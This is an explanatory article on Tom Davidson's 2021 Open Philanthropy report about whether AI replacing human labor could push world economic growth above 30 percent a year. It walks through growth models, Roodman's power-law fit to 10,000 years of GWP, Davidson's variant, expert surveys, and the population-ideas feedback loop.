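# Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth? Open Philanthropy's 2021 Report, Its Models and Its Critics

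## What the report asked, and the growth economics it needs

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of what people produce, adjusted for inflation. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of what the whole world produces in a year, which equals population multiplied by average income. GWP has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. In June 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving, published *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* by its researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson (2021) defined explosive growth as GWP growth above 30 percent a year, about ten times the rate since 1900, and asked how likely it is before 2100.

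Davidson concluded that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain. It would need AI systems that can replace human workers in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. With such systems, growth speeds up in many standard growth models, because machines that do people's work can also make more machines and find better designs. He put the probability of explosive growth above 10 percent. He also thought it highly plausible that growth will slow over the century, since slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

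The study has a one-page summary, about thirty pages of main text and a much longer set of appendices. The appendix on objections contains many of its new contributions, and other appendices give the models' equations and the reasoning behind the probability. Open Philanthropy also collected reviews of the drafts. A week before the study came out, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) explained the argument in plain language for readers without a background in economics.

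### Why a grant-maker asked about growth

Open Philanthropy funds work on the risks of advanced AI, among other causes. The larger the effects of AI on society, and the sooner they come, the stronger the case for spending on those risks. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, in a draft report that Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* dates to 2020. She used the term for AI with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and made it measurable by defining it as AI that drives GWP to grow by about 20 to 30 percent a year.

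In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra explained why she defined transformative AI by its effect. Such a definition leaves open whether one program or many different ones bring the change about, and it avoids disputes over whether software can have feelings. She granted that it gives no concrete picture of the system, so for her calculations she used a stand-in, a single trained model with copies working throughout the economy.

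Ajeya Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and about 80 percent by 2100, though she described her estimates as "very much in flux" when she first shared them in *Draft report on AI timelines*. Davidson thought these probabilities were high for such an extraordinary claim, and he looked to economics for a check. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on growth, so if economists had strong grounds to expect growth of about 3 percent a year until 2100, transformative AI in her sense could not arrive this century.

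The study asked only whether economics gives grounds for ruling out explosive growth, and Davidson concluded that it does not. This is a weaker claim than a forecast that growth will explode. A critic who wants to rule out explosive growth has to reject every theory that makes it plausible.

### What 30 percent a year means

An economy that grows at a constant yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3 percent this gives 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30 percent it gives 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years.

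| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (recent income per person in the richest economies) | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 3% (recent GWP) | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 20% (lower end of Cotra's range) | 3.8 years | 6.2 |
| 30% (Davidson's threshold) | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Ten years of 30 percent growth would expand the economy as much as 89 years of 3 percent growth. Davidson illustrates the faster pace with past technologies. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity to factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the pace, that change would have happened within four years. The threshold applies to total growth, so a field such as fundamental physics might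 move no faster than today if others made up for it. Davidson added that explosive growth would not necessarily be good for people or the planet.

### Capital, labor and technology

A growth model is a small set of equations that ties output to the inputs of production and then traces how the inputs change over time. The usual inputs are capital K (machines, buildings, equipment), labor L (workers) and the level of technology A, which stands for how much a given quantity of capital and labor yields. Many models combine them in what economists call the Cobb-Douglas form, with Y for output:

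Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. One percent more capital raises output by α percent, and one percent more labor raises it by 1 − α percent. In competitive markets α is also the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital, so economists can get it from national accounts. Davidson used about 0.4. With that value, doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.4, or 1.32, and doubling labor alone multiplies it by 1.52. Doubling both doubles output, because the exponents add up to 1. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Intuitively, a second copy of every factory, with a second set of workers, would produce the same output again.

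Capital grows through investment and shrinks through wear:

dK/dt = sY − δK

Here dK/dt is the change in capital per year, s is the fraction of output that people invest, and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Economists call capital an endogenous input because the equation explains where it comes from. An exogenous input is one whose path comes from outside the model. In most of the forecasts to 2100 that Davidson examined, labor and technology are exogenous. The number of workers comes from outside projections, often those of the United Nations, and technology improves at an assumed constant rate.

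Investment alone cannot sustain growth in such a model, because capital has diminishing returns. Davidson's example is a gift of a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them. Output rises, but a second billion helps somewhat less, and after ten billion the next laptop makes almost no difference because nobody is free to use it. In the equations, with A and L constant, every doubling of K cuts output per unit of capital by about a third, while wear per unit stays the same. If people invest 25 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year (round numbers for illustration), capital stops growing once it equals five years of output, because all investment then goes into replacement.

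Lasting growth in income per person must then come from technology. When output and capital grow at the same pace, the Cobb-Douglas equation implies that the growth rate of income per person equals the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α. If technology improves by 1.2 percent a year, income per person grows by 2 percent a year, close to the average American rate since 1870. The model matches that rate only by taking the 1.2 percent as given.

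### Ideas, returns to scale and the parameter φ

The economist Paul Romer based his theory of where technology comes from on the idea that designs are non-rival, meaning any number of factories can use the same design at once. Other inputs are rival. Only one firm can use a machine at a time, and a worker's ability to add is rival too, since the worker can be in only one place at a time. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive and then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles output without more design work. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make three times the original amount of storage. Doubling every input, including design work, therefore more than doubles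 output, which is called increasing returns to scale. In the Cobb-Douglas equation, output quadruples when A, K and L all double.

Increasing returns speed up growth only if the inputs grow in response to output. Davidson calls an input accumulable when higher output makes its stock grow faster, as it does for capital through investment. If capital is the only input, output is Y = K^α, people invest a fraction s of output and nothing wears out, then capital grows at the rate s·K^(α−1). As capital accumulates, this rate falls if α is 0.4, stays constant if α is 1, and rises by about 15 percent with each doubling of capital if α is 1.2. The same reasoning applies to several inputs. If the exponents of the accumulable inputs add up to more than 1, doubling them all more than doubles output, and growth tends to be super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself rises. Growth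 can fail to accelerate if one of those inputs, possibly technology, becomes much harder to increase as it grows.

Models that explain technology therefore need an equation for new ideas. The general form is

dA/dt = δ·A^φ·X^λ

where X is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive research is. (It shares its letter with the wear on capital by convention and has no other connection with it.) The exponent λ measures how much is gained by putting more people on research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5 they find only 1.4 times as many, as happens when teams duplicate one another's work.

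The exponent φ (phi) measures how the existing stock of ideas affects the finding of more. Two effects pull against each other. Earlier researchers may have made the easy discoveries and left the difficult ones, which economists call fishing out. Earlier discoveries also give later researchers better tools, the effect of standing on shoulders. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth of technology, δ·X^λ / A^(1−φ), and shows what each value of φ implies:

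- If φ equals 1, A drops out, and a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth forever. Romer's model has this form. He conceded that unbounded growth was then "more like an assumption than a result", and that only evidence could settle whether research opportunities run out.
- If φ is above 1, growth accelerates even when research effort stays the same.
- If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. With λ at 1 and φ at 0, research effort has to double every time technology doubles, just to hold the growth rate. With φ at −1 it has to quadruple.

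Estimates from twentieth-century American data put φ well below 1. Technology can then grow steadily only if research effort keeps growing, and its long-run growth rate is λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of X. If λ is 1, φ is −1 and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent a year. Economists call these models semi-endogenous because research explains technology, but its long-run pace depends on growth in the number of researchers, which usually means population growth. Charles Jones, who developed the approach, gives the general rule in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that long-run growth is the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. Davidson considered these models the best account of growth since 1900. They are also why he took both of his extreme outcomes seriously. In these models, technological progress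 nearly stops if the population stops growing, while AI researchers, whose number can rise with output, would remove that limit.

### Three stories and five premises

Davidson described three views of future growth. In the standard story, income per person in the most advanced economies has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and growth will stay near its recent rate or fall. In the explosive growth story, the growth rate has risen over 10,000 years and will rise again, past 30 percent a year by 2100. In the ignorance story, nobody understands the earlier increases well enough to rule out another or to count on one.

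The full argument that AI could bring about the explosive growth story has five premises:

1. Growth accelerated in the past because of a feedback loop: more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas.
2. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, and growth stopped accelerating.
3. AI that can replace workers in both production and research would restore the loop, with machines in the place of the additional people. Economists still dispute how complete the replacement must be; Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, holds that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links" in production.
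4. Nothing else, such as regulation, scarce materials or slow experiments, keeps growth below 30 percent.
5. AI of this kind arrives early enough for growth to reach 30 percent before 2100.

The conclusion depends less on the premises about the past than on those about bottlenecks and timing. If historians showed that growth sped up for some other reason, such as a one-time change around the industrial revolution, the analogy between people and machines would be much weaker. Davidson could still use the models that economists designed for growth since 1900, which do not depend on what happened before 1880. Many of them give explosive growth once capital can substitute for labor. But if the premise about bottlenecks or the one about timing is false, AI will not produce explosive growth this century.

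## Ten thousand years of growth data and the forecasts fitted to them

The standard story and the explosive growth story use different data. The standard story uses frontier GDP per capita, which is output per person in the countries with the most advanced technology. The usual example is the United States, where the Great Depression of the 1930s is the only large departure from steady growth since 1870. Many economists split GWP growth into frontier growth, catch-up by poorer countries and population growth. Catch-up ends when a country reaches the frontier, and population growth is slowing, so a forecast for 2100 depends mostly on frontier growth. If the American trend continues, GWP will grow by slightly more than 2 percent a year.

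The explosive growth story uses data on gross world product (GWP) over the last 10,000 years. In the series that Davidson relied on, growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold rises took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If another took only a few decades, growth would pass 30 percent this century. However, this projection depends heavily on the starting date. If a third rise had started in 1900 and been shorter than the second by the same proportion, it would have ended around 1940, but growth has stayed near 3 percent.

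Davidson gave the frontier record more weight for the next few decades because its data are recent and of better quality. For later dates he gave more weight to the long record, because it covers more of the ways growth has changed.

### Where the GWP figures come from

Annual GWP figures start only in 1950, so researchers have to construct any longer series. David Roodman, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built one for *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the paper behind the best-known explosive forecast. For each date, he multiplied an estimate of world population by an estimate of average income. The population figures back to 10,000 BCE come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 compilation. The income figures come from the economist Angus Maddison, who estimated them for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and a series of later dates.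 For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumed a subsistence income of $400 per person a year. For dates between Maddison's early estimates, he assumed that income rose in step with population.

Estimated income per person before 1500 ranges only from $400 to about $570, so growth in that part of the series is almost entirely population growth. Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because later authors copied or adjusted earlier figures. The link between income and population also produces errors. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death killed much of the population, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

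Other methods of estimating ancient incomes can reverse the direction of change. In a GWP series published in 1998, the economist Bradford De Long inferred ancient incomes from the relation between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. His method gives a rise in income per person from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's estimates show a small fall.

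A database that climate researchers use gives rough error ranges for the population figures: 1 percent either way for 2000, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1, and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Roodman used these ranges to weight the data, so the oldest observations count about a third as much as modern ones.

### A power law that reaches infinity

Roodman fitted the series with an equation in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Without its random part, and leaving out a small constant for wear and decay, it is

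dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B)

where Y is GWP, and s and B are constants to estimate from the data. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, s·Y^B. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of GWP then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

Output in this equation becomes infinite at a definite date. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes only 68 percent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, about 3.2 times as long as the first doubling. If T is the year of infinite output, the solution for the growth rate has a simple form:

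growth rate = 1 / (B·(T − t))

Growth thus increases tenfold whenever the time remaining until T falls to a tenth.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the same equation to 2,000 years of world population, and their curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. World population now grows by only about 1 percent a year, so the curve stopped fitting long before that date. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's post explaining his model to general readers, made a similar point about a 1993 population model by the economist Michael Kremer. That model fitted the data until a couple of centuries ago and then failed, because people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. The commenter called this "the natural fate of models of early growth of anything".

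Earlier papers had mostly fitted a single curve to the data. Roodman added random shocks at every instant, so that actual history is one of many paths the same equation could have produced, and forecasts can be given probabilities. He chose the parameter values that make each observation most probable given the one before it. In his preferred version, the data start in 10,000 BCE. After 1950 he used only one observation per decade, because short-term swings in annual figures would bias the estimate of B downward.

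The model's median forecast is that output becomes infinite in 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Most observations since 10,000 BCE lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Given the size of the economy in 2019, the fitted model puts the chance that output never becomes infinite at about 1 in 10^69. This probability is so small because of the form of the equation, and it does not measure how much to trust the equation. Davidson used the same model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30 percent, and got a median of 2043 with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065.

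Infinite output would break the laws of physics, so Roodman took the result as a sign that the equation leaves out something that becomes important at high growth, possibly natural resources. When he added an equation in which economic activity depletes them, simulated output shot up and then fell to zero. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than standard growth theory suggests, and that output could either rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

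The more immediate problem is that the model overestimates current growth. With T at 2047 and B at 0.55, the formula gives growth of 7 percent in 2020, which is also Davidson's figure for the model's median. Actual growth before the pandemic was about 3 percent. The gap arises because the model's random shocks are independent across periods. It therefore treats the slow growth of recent decades as bad luck that has no bearing on the next decade, so growth returns to the curve at once. In real economies, growth in nearby periods is more alike than the model assumes.

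In the formula, growth of 3 percent corresponds to about 60 years remaining until T, so output would become infinite around 2080 and the first year of 30 percent growth would come in the mid-2070s. Starting from the actual growth rate therefore delays the forecast by about three decades, even if one accepts the rest of the equation.

### A forecast anchored to recent growth

Davidson built a variant that starts from the growth rate the world actually has. He called it the growth multiplier model, and in places the growth-differences model. It works as follows:

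1. Divide past GWP into periods in each of which the economy grew 1.6-fold, and calculate the average growth rate in each.
2. Divide each period's growth rate by that of the period before. The result is a growth multiplier. If growth went from 2 to 3 percent, the multiplier is 1.5.
3. Draw one multiplier at random from the historical list and multiply the current growth rate by it. This gives the growth rate during the next 1.6-fold expansion.
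4. Work out how long that expansion takes, add the drawn multiplier to the list, and repeat.

At 3 percent growth, for example, a 1.6-fold expansion takes about 16 years. If the multiplier is 1.25, growth during the next expansion is 3.75 percent, and the expansion takes about 13 years. Historically, growth has risen by about 40 percent on average with each doubling of GWP, which implies a multiplier of roughly 1.25 for each 1.6-fold expansion. Eleven such steps would bring growth from 3 percent to above 30 percent in about 75 years. The random draws spread the results widely around this path, because some historical multipliers are below 1.

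| Chance of growth above 30 percent | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | 2034 | 2043 | 2065 |
| Davidson's variant, all data weighted equally | 2035 | 2082 | 2870 |
| Davidson's variant, older data discounted | 2036 | 2093 | Never in 15% of runs |

The early end of the range hardly moves, because a few large multipliers in a row can still bring explosive growth in the 2030s. The late end moves later by centuries, because a few small ones can delay it almost indefinitely. The length of the periods matters less, since replacing the factor of 1.6 with one between 1.05 and 3 shifts the median by no more than ten years either way.

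The last row of the table discounts older data, on the reasoning that recent growth is a better guide to the coming century than Bronze Age growth. At Davidson's preferred rate, an observation loses 10 percent of its weight for each time the economy has doubled since. An observation from 1940 counts 73 percent as much as one from 2000, one from 1820 counts 53 percent, and one from 3000 BCE counts 23 percent. The discount delays the median by about ten years, to around 2090.

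Steeper discounts delay the median much more, by 46 years if an observation loses 20 percent of its weight at each halving and by 190 years if it loses 30 percent. (With periods of doubling instead of 1.6-fold growth, the delays are only 19 and 34 years.) Davidson rejected discounts of 20 percent or more as unreasonable because they base a forecast for many decades almost entirely on the last fifty years. But someone who thinks growth works differently now that higher output no longer leads to more births has a reason to discount steeply, and Davidson conceded that his own rate might be "an unhappy compromise" for this reason.

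The variant does not independently support acceleration, because Davidson measured changes in growth as ratios by analogy with Roodman's equation. If he had measured them as differences in percentage points, explosive growth would come much later. He admitted that the modeling choices look arbitrary apart from that analogy. However, he thought the variant overcorrects, because growth is likely to return somewhat toward its long-run trend after a slow period and the variant does not allow for this. A model between Roodman's and the variant would be more realistic, but he did not build one.

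Neither model contains any information about AI. For the case where AI cannot raise growth for another thirty years, Davidson suggested keeping growth on its current path until then and letting it accelerate only afterwards. This moves the median date for explosive growth to about 2110, but leaves a substantial chance that it happens before 2100.

### Checks against the data

Errors in the ancient figures hardly affect the forecast dates. When Roodman refitted his model after dividing every GWP figure by its error factor, about 2.7 for the oldest data, the median year of infinite output moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising every figure instead moved it to 2043. Switching to De Long's series made more difference. With both series cut off in 2000, the switch moved the median from 2031 to 2022. That nine-year shift is larger than the "less than five years" in Davidson's summary of these checks.

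The dates are stable because growth was much slower in the distant past than today, and any curve that lets the growth rate rise smoothly between the two will accelerate. The checks do not show that growth rose smoothly. Davidson thought the ancient data were poor enough that growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. In that case, the growth rate may have risen only once, during the centuries around the industrial revolution, and the power law would describe a smooth acceleration that did not happen.

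He also fitted Roodman's model to shorter stretches of the data, starting in 10,000 BCE, 2000 BCE, and the years 1, 1000, 1300, 1600 and 1800. Every version eventually gives explosive growth, but the chance of it by 2100 is above 50 percent only if the data start in 1300 or earlier. Models of this type that use only data from 1950 onward typically give growth that slows and levels off. The forecast therefore depends on including several centuries of growth far below the modern rate.

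Roodman tested the model on recent decades by fitting it only to the data before each date and checking where actual GWP fell among the simulated outcomes. GWP was higher than the model predicted in the first century of the industrial revolution and has been lower since 1960. In 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 it fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles. Davidson considered this a moderate reason to distrust the model. The four results look worse together, because if shocks really were independent, four particular observations in a row would all fall below the 30th percentile less than 1 percent of the time. Either shocks persist for decades, as the variant assumes, or the pattern of growth has changed.

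Growth had slowed before and later sped up again. From 200 BCE to 1000 CE it was slower than in the preceding thousand years, and between 1200 and 1400 the world economy did not grow at all. The recent slowdown is shorter, but the economy has grown far more during it. GWP multiplied by 5.4 between 1970 and 2020, compared with 1.7 during the twelve centuries of the ancient slowdown. If size drives acceleration, as the power law implies, growth should have sped up a great deal during such an expansion. Davidson took this as weak evidence that some systematic cause, rather than chance, is holding growth down.

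Data from frontier economies give stronger evidence of a break from the super-exponential trend. Growth in American output per person sped up through the nineteenth century and then stayed constant. Davidson estimated that growth in frontier economies has not accelerated for about 120 years, during which their output grew 10- to 15-fold. He estimated that this departure from the trend is two to three times as large as the one in GWP. Roodman also fitted his model to French GDP per capita, as a stand-in for the frontier, and every observation after 1870 lies below the model's median.

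One-time changes may even have raised growth at the frontier above its underlying rate. More women entered paid work, education improved, and employers opened skilled jobs to people they had excluded. Chang-Tai Hsieh and co-authors (2013) attributed 20 to 40 percent of recent American growth in output per person to better use of talent. Spending on research also rose as a share of output, which should have raised growth if the power law applied to the frontier.

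A defender of the long-run trend can reply that frontier progress comes in spurts and that catch-up growth fills the gaps. Davidson said it would be a surprising coincidence if catch-up growth had offset every pause at the frontier and so kept the GWP curve smooth. He concluded that the frontier record should make people less confident in the explosive growth story and more inclined to the ignorance story.

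The model also fails before 10,000 BCE. When Roodman started the data a million years ago, the fitted equation gave a 98 percent chance that output would never take off from its starting level. Of 99 simulated histories, one led to sustained growth and the rest declined. He suggested that humanity may have been extremely lucky, or that the equation may leave out too much, including the link between income and population that kept early societies near subsistence. He thought the second explanation was surely at least partly true. Davidson gave the failure little weight because ideas could spread quickly only once people had language, and people could accumulate little capital before they settled in one place.

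For population alone, Roodman's median year of infinity is 2175, which reflects the worldwide fall in birth rates. The fit is much worse for GWP per capita and French GDP per capita. A typical simulated history that starts in 10,000 BCE reaches infinite income by 6600 BCE, because the equation cannot easily reproduce both thousands of years of near-constant income and the sudden rise of the last few centuries.

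### Forecasts from modern data

Economists who project growth to 2100 generally use data from after 1900 or 1950. Low-frequency forecasting is one of their methods. It filters out short swings such as business cycles and projects the slower movements that remain. Christensen and co-authors (2018) applied it to GWP per capita since 1900. Müller and co-authors (2019) applied it to the GDP per capita of many countries at once, and allowed poorer countries to approach the frontier over time. As Davidson describes them, both models give growth in year t the form

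g(t) = μ + u(t)

where μ is a constant and u is a component that can stay above or below zero for a long time but averages out to zero. Both give average growth of about 2 percent a year until 2100, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. Growth of 30 percent lies more than 25 standard deviations away.

That distance comes more from the equation than from the evidence. Because μ is constant, long-run growth cannot rise, so the model allows explosive growth only if μ has been very high all along and u has happened to cancel it for a century. Even if the data showed clear acceleration, the model would estimate a constant μ, probably near the average growth rate in the data. Growth models with exogenous technology have a similar restriction. A 2012 model by Fouré and co-authors allows technology to improve faster as more people go to university, but its estimates come from modern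 data and give only moderate, bounded gains.

There are good reasons to build a forecast this way. Frontier growth has not accelerated since 1900, and a forecaster can reasonably leave out a possibility that the chosen data don't support. Modern figures are far more reliable than ancient ones. They also come from a period when rising output no longer meant rising population, which will remain true in the coming decades unless something changes. The methods were originally meant for forecasts over a few decades, when a change of growth regime is less likely.

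That possibility is harder to leave out over eighty years. Davidson suggested giving a low-frequency model a parameter that lets long-run growth speed up or slow down. He suspected that the model, fitted to data from after 1900, would show growth that is very probably sub-exponential, with a small chance of slight acceleration. Slight acceleration eventually leads to explosive growth, so the probability of explosive growth would still be small, but much larger than 25 standard deviations implies.

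Davidson considered a survey of experts the strongest evidence for the standard story, because people can take into account what these equations leave out. Christensen and co-authors asked economists nominated by their peers to forecast the average growth of GWP per capita until 2100, giving a median and four other percentiles. The combined answers fit a normal distribution with a mean of 2.1 percent and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. No expert's 90th percentile was above 6 percent. An expert could in principle have given such answers while thinking explosive growth 9 percent likely, but the normal distributions that fit the answers put its probability far below 1 percent.

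Davidson had three reservations about the survey:

- The experts did not specialize in such forecasts. On average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specializing in it.
- Their materials covered growth from 1900 to 2000 and included a warm-up question about recent American growth. They contained nothing about the longer record or about AI.
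- No question asked about explosive growth, and the experts had no opportunity to comment on outcomes that they thought less than 10 percent likely.

People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The survey included a reminder about overconfidence and three practice questions, but such measures rarely remove the bias. The experts also had to forecast an average growth rate. Growth of 2 percent for seventy years followed by ten years at 30 percent averages only about 5 percent a year. An expert who expected an explosion in the 2090s could therefore have given a figure that looks unremarkable.

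Davidson did not know how the experts arrived at their answers, so it is unclear how much the survey adds to the models. Their agreement adds little if they mostly relied on the same models and the same post-1900 data, but much more if they considered a return to acceleration and rejected it.

Davidson's choice of forecast depended on whether AI comes to replace human workers. If it does, he would trust something between Roodman's model and his own variant, although he thought no model reliable in that situation. If it does not, he would trust the economists. This approach assumes that the acceleration before 1900 came from a process that AI could restart, and a curve fitted to GWP alone cannot show whether that is true.

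## How more output once produced more people and more ideas

To explain the earlier acceleration, Davidson looked at the inputs to production, especially which of them are accumulable. He defines an input X as accumulable if its change per year, dX/dt, increases with output Y.

- Capital is accumulable. Its change per year is sY − δK, so if people invest 25 percent of output, an extra $100 of output adds $25 of machines and buildings.
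- Land is not accumulable. Its quantity stays the same however much people produce.
- Population was accumulable while food was scarce, because more food allowed the population to grow. In richer countries this ended around 1880. Since then, higher output for a given number of people has gone with slower population growth.
- Technology is accumulable if output pays for research, or if output feeds people who then have ideas.

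An input is accumulable if higher output leads to more of it, but an input can also grow for a long time for other reasons. The American population has kept growing since 1880, for example, though higher output was no longer the cause. Growth forecasts that take population from outside projections leave out any effect of output on population.

### Once around the loop

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of the feedback loop out of two old ideas. One is Malthus's claim that the available technology limits population. The other, from the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, is that a larger population contains more potential inventors. The model has no capital, and output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land T:

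Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α)

The exponent on land, 1 − α, is land's share of income. Kremer considered one-third a generous estimate, since sharecropping landlords usually took less than half the crop, and even very poor economies have some work that needs little land. This makes α two-thirds.

Suppose that new ideas double A. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Output doubles. The same people work the same land, so income per person doubles too.
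2. Population grows, because income is above the level at which births and deaths balance. Each additional worker adds less than the one before, since land is fixed, so income per person falls again. It is back at its old level once population has grown eightfold.
3. Output is then eight times what it was at the start. All of the gain has gone into more people and none into higher living standards.
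4. There are eight times as many potential inventors. If each has the same chance of finding something as before, new ideas arrive eight times as fast, and everyone can use each of them.

Having eight times as many inventors does not guarantee faster progress in percentage terms. That depends on φ, which measures how the existing stock of ideas affects the discovery of new ones. If φ is 1, technology now grows eight times as fast. If φ is −2.1, as Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2020) estimated for the United States, the same percentage gain takes 8.6 times as much research as it did before A doubled. Research effort has risen only eightfold, so the feedback loop is slightly too weak to speed up growth, and the growth rate of technology falls by about 7 percent.

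### Why the growth rate itself can rise

In an economy where output is Y = K^α and capital, the only input, never wears out, growth rises with each doubling of capital if α is above 1. With α at 1.2, each doubling raises output, and investment with it, 2.3-fold. Investment therefore grows faster than the capital stock, and growth that starts at 2 percent a year reaches 8 percent after ten doublings. With α at 0.4, it would fall to 0.03 percent over the same ten doublings.

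If a fixed fraction of capital wears out each year and the stock is small, investment may not replace what is lost. Output then falls, which reduces investment further. An economy with increasing returns to inputs that can be accumulated can therefore accelerate or decline toward zero, depending on where it starts.

### The conditions in Kremer, Jones and Roodman

With several inputs, growth accelerates if the accumulable ones together are important enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In Kremer's general model, the equation for new ideas is dA/dt = g·p^λ·A^φ, with population p as the research effort and g for research productivity per person. While population stays at the limit that technology sets, its growth rate is proportional to

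p^(λ − (1−φ)(1−α))

Population growth rises with population if this exponent is positive, which requires α to exceed 1 − λ/(1−φ). With λ at 1 and φ at −2.1, the threshold is 0.68, and Kremer's cautious value of α falls just short of it. In a version with capital, he also considered a land share of 0.1, which raises the exponent to 0.69, so growth clearly accelerates. If research was as hard as Bloom and co-authors measured, then whether the loop could still accelerate growth depends on how much land limited production.

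The historical exponent seems to have been higher still. Kremer estimated it from a million years of world population data and got values between 0.9 and 1.4. To match both that record and modern growth, he needed a λ of 1.2 and a φ of 0.4. A λ above 1 means that each person finds more ideas when the population is larger, for instance because cities bring people together. The twentieth-century estimate of φ gives a much weaker loop than Kremer found. Either ideas were easier to find in earlier times, or something besides the loop also sped up growth.

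Kremer took much of his approach from the demographer Ronald Lee. In Lee's 1988 model, population growth rises with income per person, and technology improves faster when there are more people. Lee followed the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that people adopt new methods when existing ones can no longer feed them. Kremer objected that rising incomes should then have weakened the incentive to invent, but that over most of history income and the pace of invention rose together. Lee's equations make growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so growth can keep speeding up without output ever becoming infinite.

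*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999, published in 2001) adds a choice about how many children to have. Its condition has the same form as Kremer's, except that the exponent on ideas in production, σ, need not be 1. Labor's exponent must exceed 1 − σλ/(1−φ). Jones took his population figures from Kremer, so the two models do not test the loop on independent evidence. In Jones's simulation, people produce 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BCE. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and knowledge from earlier discoveries for a factor of 4. The loop therefore operates in this model, but the largest of the three factors, 245, comes from better property rights, meaning that society spends a larger share of its resources on rewarding inventors.

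Roodman made capital accumulable as well. In Davidson's simplified version, with W for land, his equations are:

Y = A·K^α·L^β·W^(1−α−β)

dK/dt = s_K·Y − δ_K·K

dL/dt = s_L·Y − δ_L·L

dA/dt = s_A·A^φ·Y − δ_A·A

Society spends a fixed fraction of output on each of capital, people and technology, and a fixed fraction of each wears out, dies or is forgotten. Labor follows the same equation as machines. Without wear, capital and labor are both proportional to all the output produced so far, and technology is proportional to that total raised to the power 1/(1−φ). The economy then behaves like the one-input case, with the exponent

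m = α + β + 1/(1−φ)

Growth accelerates if m is above 1. If α + β is 0.9, so that land's share is 0.1, m is above 1 for any φ above −9.

Roodman's φ differs from the one Bloom and co-authors estimated because his equation uses economic output as the input to research, while theirs uses the number of researchers. Output per person rises with technology, so his φ must be lower by about 1 or a little more to fit the same research record. Their estimate of −2.1 is equivalent to about −3 in his equation, far above the threshold of −9.

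The condition determines only whether growth accelerates, not how quickly. With φ at −3, m is 1.15, and each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 9 percent. In the power law that Roodman fitted to 12,000 years of GWP, each doubling raises the growth rate by 46 percent. These equations would match that only if φ were about 0.2. Here too, the research record of the last century is not enough to explain how fast growth sped up in earlier times.

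### The demographic transition

Demographers call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. In Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States, fertility has fallen since about 1880 while income per person has risen. Economists have proposed several reasons. As wages rise, parents, especially women, give up more income to care for children. Parents also spend more on educating each child, and the way income passes between generations has changed.

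In Kremer's full model, the loop produces this change by itself. Population takes time to adjust to income, and people can reproduce only so fast. While technology improves slowly, population keeps up and income per person stays near its old level. As technology speeds up, population falls behind and income per person starts to rise. Eventually income is high enough that further increases lead people to have fewer children, and population growth declines. In the economists Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, fast technological progress leads parents to have fewer children and educate them more.

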